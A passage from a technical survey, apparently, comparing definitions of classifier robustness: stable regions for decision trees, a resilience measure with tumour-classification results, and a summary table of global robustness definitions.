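- 9 < x_1 ≤ 11 and 5 < x_2 ≤ 8.

Everywhere else the answer is stable. The input (8, 6.3) is outside all three regions, so no attack works there. But if its neighbourhood extends 0.5 in each direction, it includes (8, 5.9), which lies in the first region. The tree is therefore robust at (8, 6.3) but not resilient.

For a single tree, the analysis took less than a second, even at a depth of 15. For an ensemble, where many trees vote, the number of combinations grows exponentially, so the program finds only part of the stable region. The result is still sound but may underestimate the classifier's stability. An ensemble of 9 trees took seconds, and one of 17 took about 16 minutes.

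The extra demand can reverse a comparison. These are results for two single trees of depth 5 that classify breast tumours:

| Training | Accurate | Accurate and robust | Resilient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Against attacks | 95.6% | 94.1% | 79.3% |

The tree trained against attacks is better by the usual measure, but many of its test inputs lie just outside the regions where an attack works.

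Calzavara and colleagues also point out that the stable region turns any existing classifier into one with ⊥, which answers inside the region and abstains outside it. Leino and colleagues had to retrain their networks to get this guarantee, but this method leaves the tree unchanged. Abstaining can still lose many correct answers. An ordinary tree of depth 5 for another dataset, Cod-RNA, was 87.4% accurate, but would answer only 43.3% of test inputs correctly after this change.

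### The definitions side by side

"Non-constant" in the table means that a classifier that gives more than one answer can satisfy the definition on a connected domain such as the pixel box.

| Definition | What it covers | Non-constant? | Retraining | What a user learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted global robustness | Every pair within ε | No | Cannot help | Only that the classifier is constant |
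| Asymmetric, with confidence | Every pair within ε with at least one confident input | Yes | Optional, but often needed for a useful ε | No change up to ε alters a confident answer |
| Symmetric, with confidence | Every pair within ε with two confident inputs | Yes | Optional, but often needed for a useful ε | Confident answers within ε of each other agree |
| ⊥ from Lipschitz bounds | Every pair within ε with two answers | Yes | Needed in practice | Answers within ε agree, and each is stable up to ε/2 |
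| ⊥ from a stable region (trees) | Every input in the region, under every allowed attack | Yes | Not needed | No allowed attack changes an answer to another class |
| Output difference | Every pair within ε | Yes | Not needed for a large δ | Outputs move by at most δ; the class is fixed only for margins above 2δ |
| Dependency fairness | All inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute | Yes | Only if the network uses the attribute | The attribute alone never changes the answer |
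| Probabilistic program | Random generated inputs and random changes | Yes | Not needed | The estimated share of inputs whose class random changes rarely alter |
| gRoMA | Random sample images and random changes | Yes | Not needed | How often a class's score stays within δ, on average |
| Resilience | Test inputs, their neighbours and all attacks on them | Yes | Not needed | The share of test inputs that are correct and stable, along with their neighbours |
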